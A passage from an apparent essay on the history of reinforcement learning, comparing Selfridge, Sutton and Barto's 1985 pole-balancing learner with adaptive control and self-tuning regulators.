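The engineer calculates the four weights from the equations of motion. If the pole becomes ten times heavier, those weights may no longer be suitable, and the controller cannot change them.

The criticism is much weaker against adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with such changes. A self-tuning regulator estimates the properties of a machine from its recent behaviour and recalculates the weights as it runs. The heavier pole changes only one number in a known set of equations, so the regulator could probably estimate the new mass from a few seconds of movement and keep the pole up with few falls or none, whereas the learning program fell 20 times. Selfridge and colleagues also said that gradual changes, such as wear in the bearings, were clearly not feasible to handle analytically. That claim was too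 strong, because adaptive controllers handle slow drift best.

But someone has to give a self-tuning regulator equations of the right form and a target to aim at, and the learning program started with neither. To add a new requirement to the learning program, such as the forbidden angle, the researchers only needed to add a penalty. With a regulator, an engineer would have had to work out a suitable new motion for the pole.

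In 1985, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto wrote that their method owed more to artificial intelligence than to conventional adaptive control. That may be true of its history, but the two fields were working on the same problem. Sutton and Barto later described the relationship more accurately in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1991), written with Williams, which presented reinforcement learning as a "direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems". "Direct" here means that the program adjusts its behaviour without first estimating a model. Selfridge and colleagues didn't run an adaptive controller on their tasks, so it is unclear how many more times the pole fell because their program had no model.
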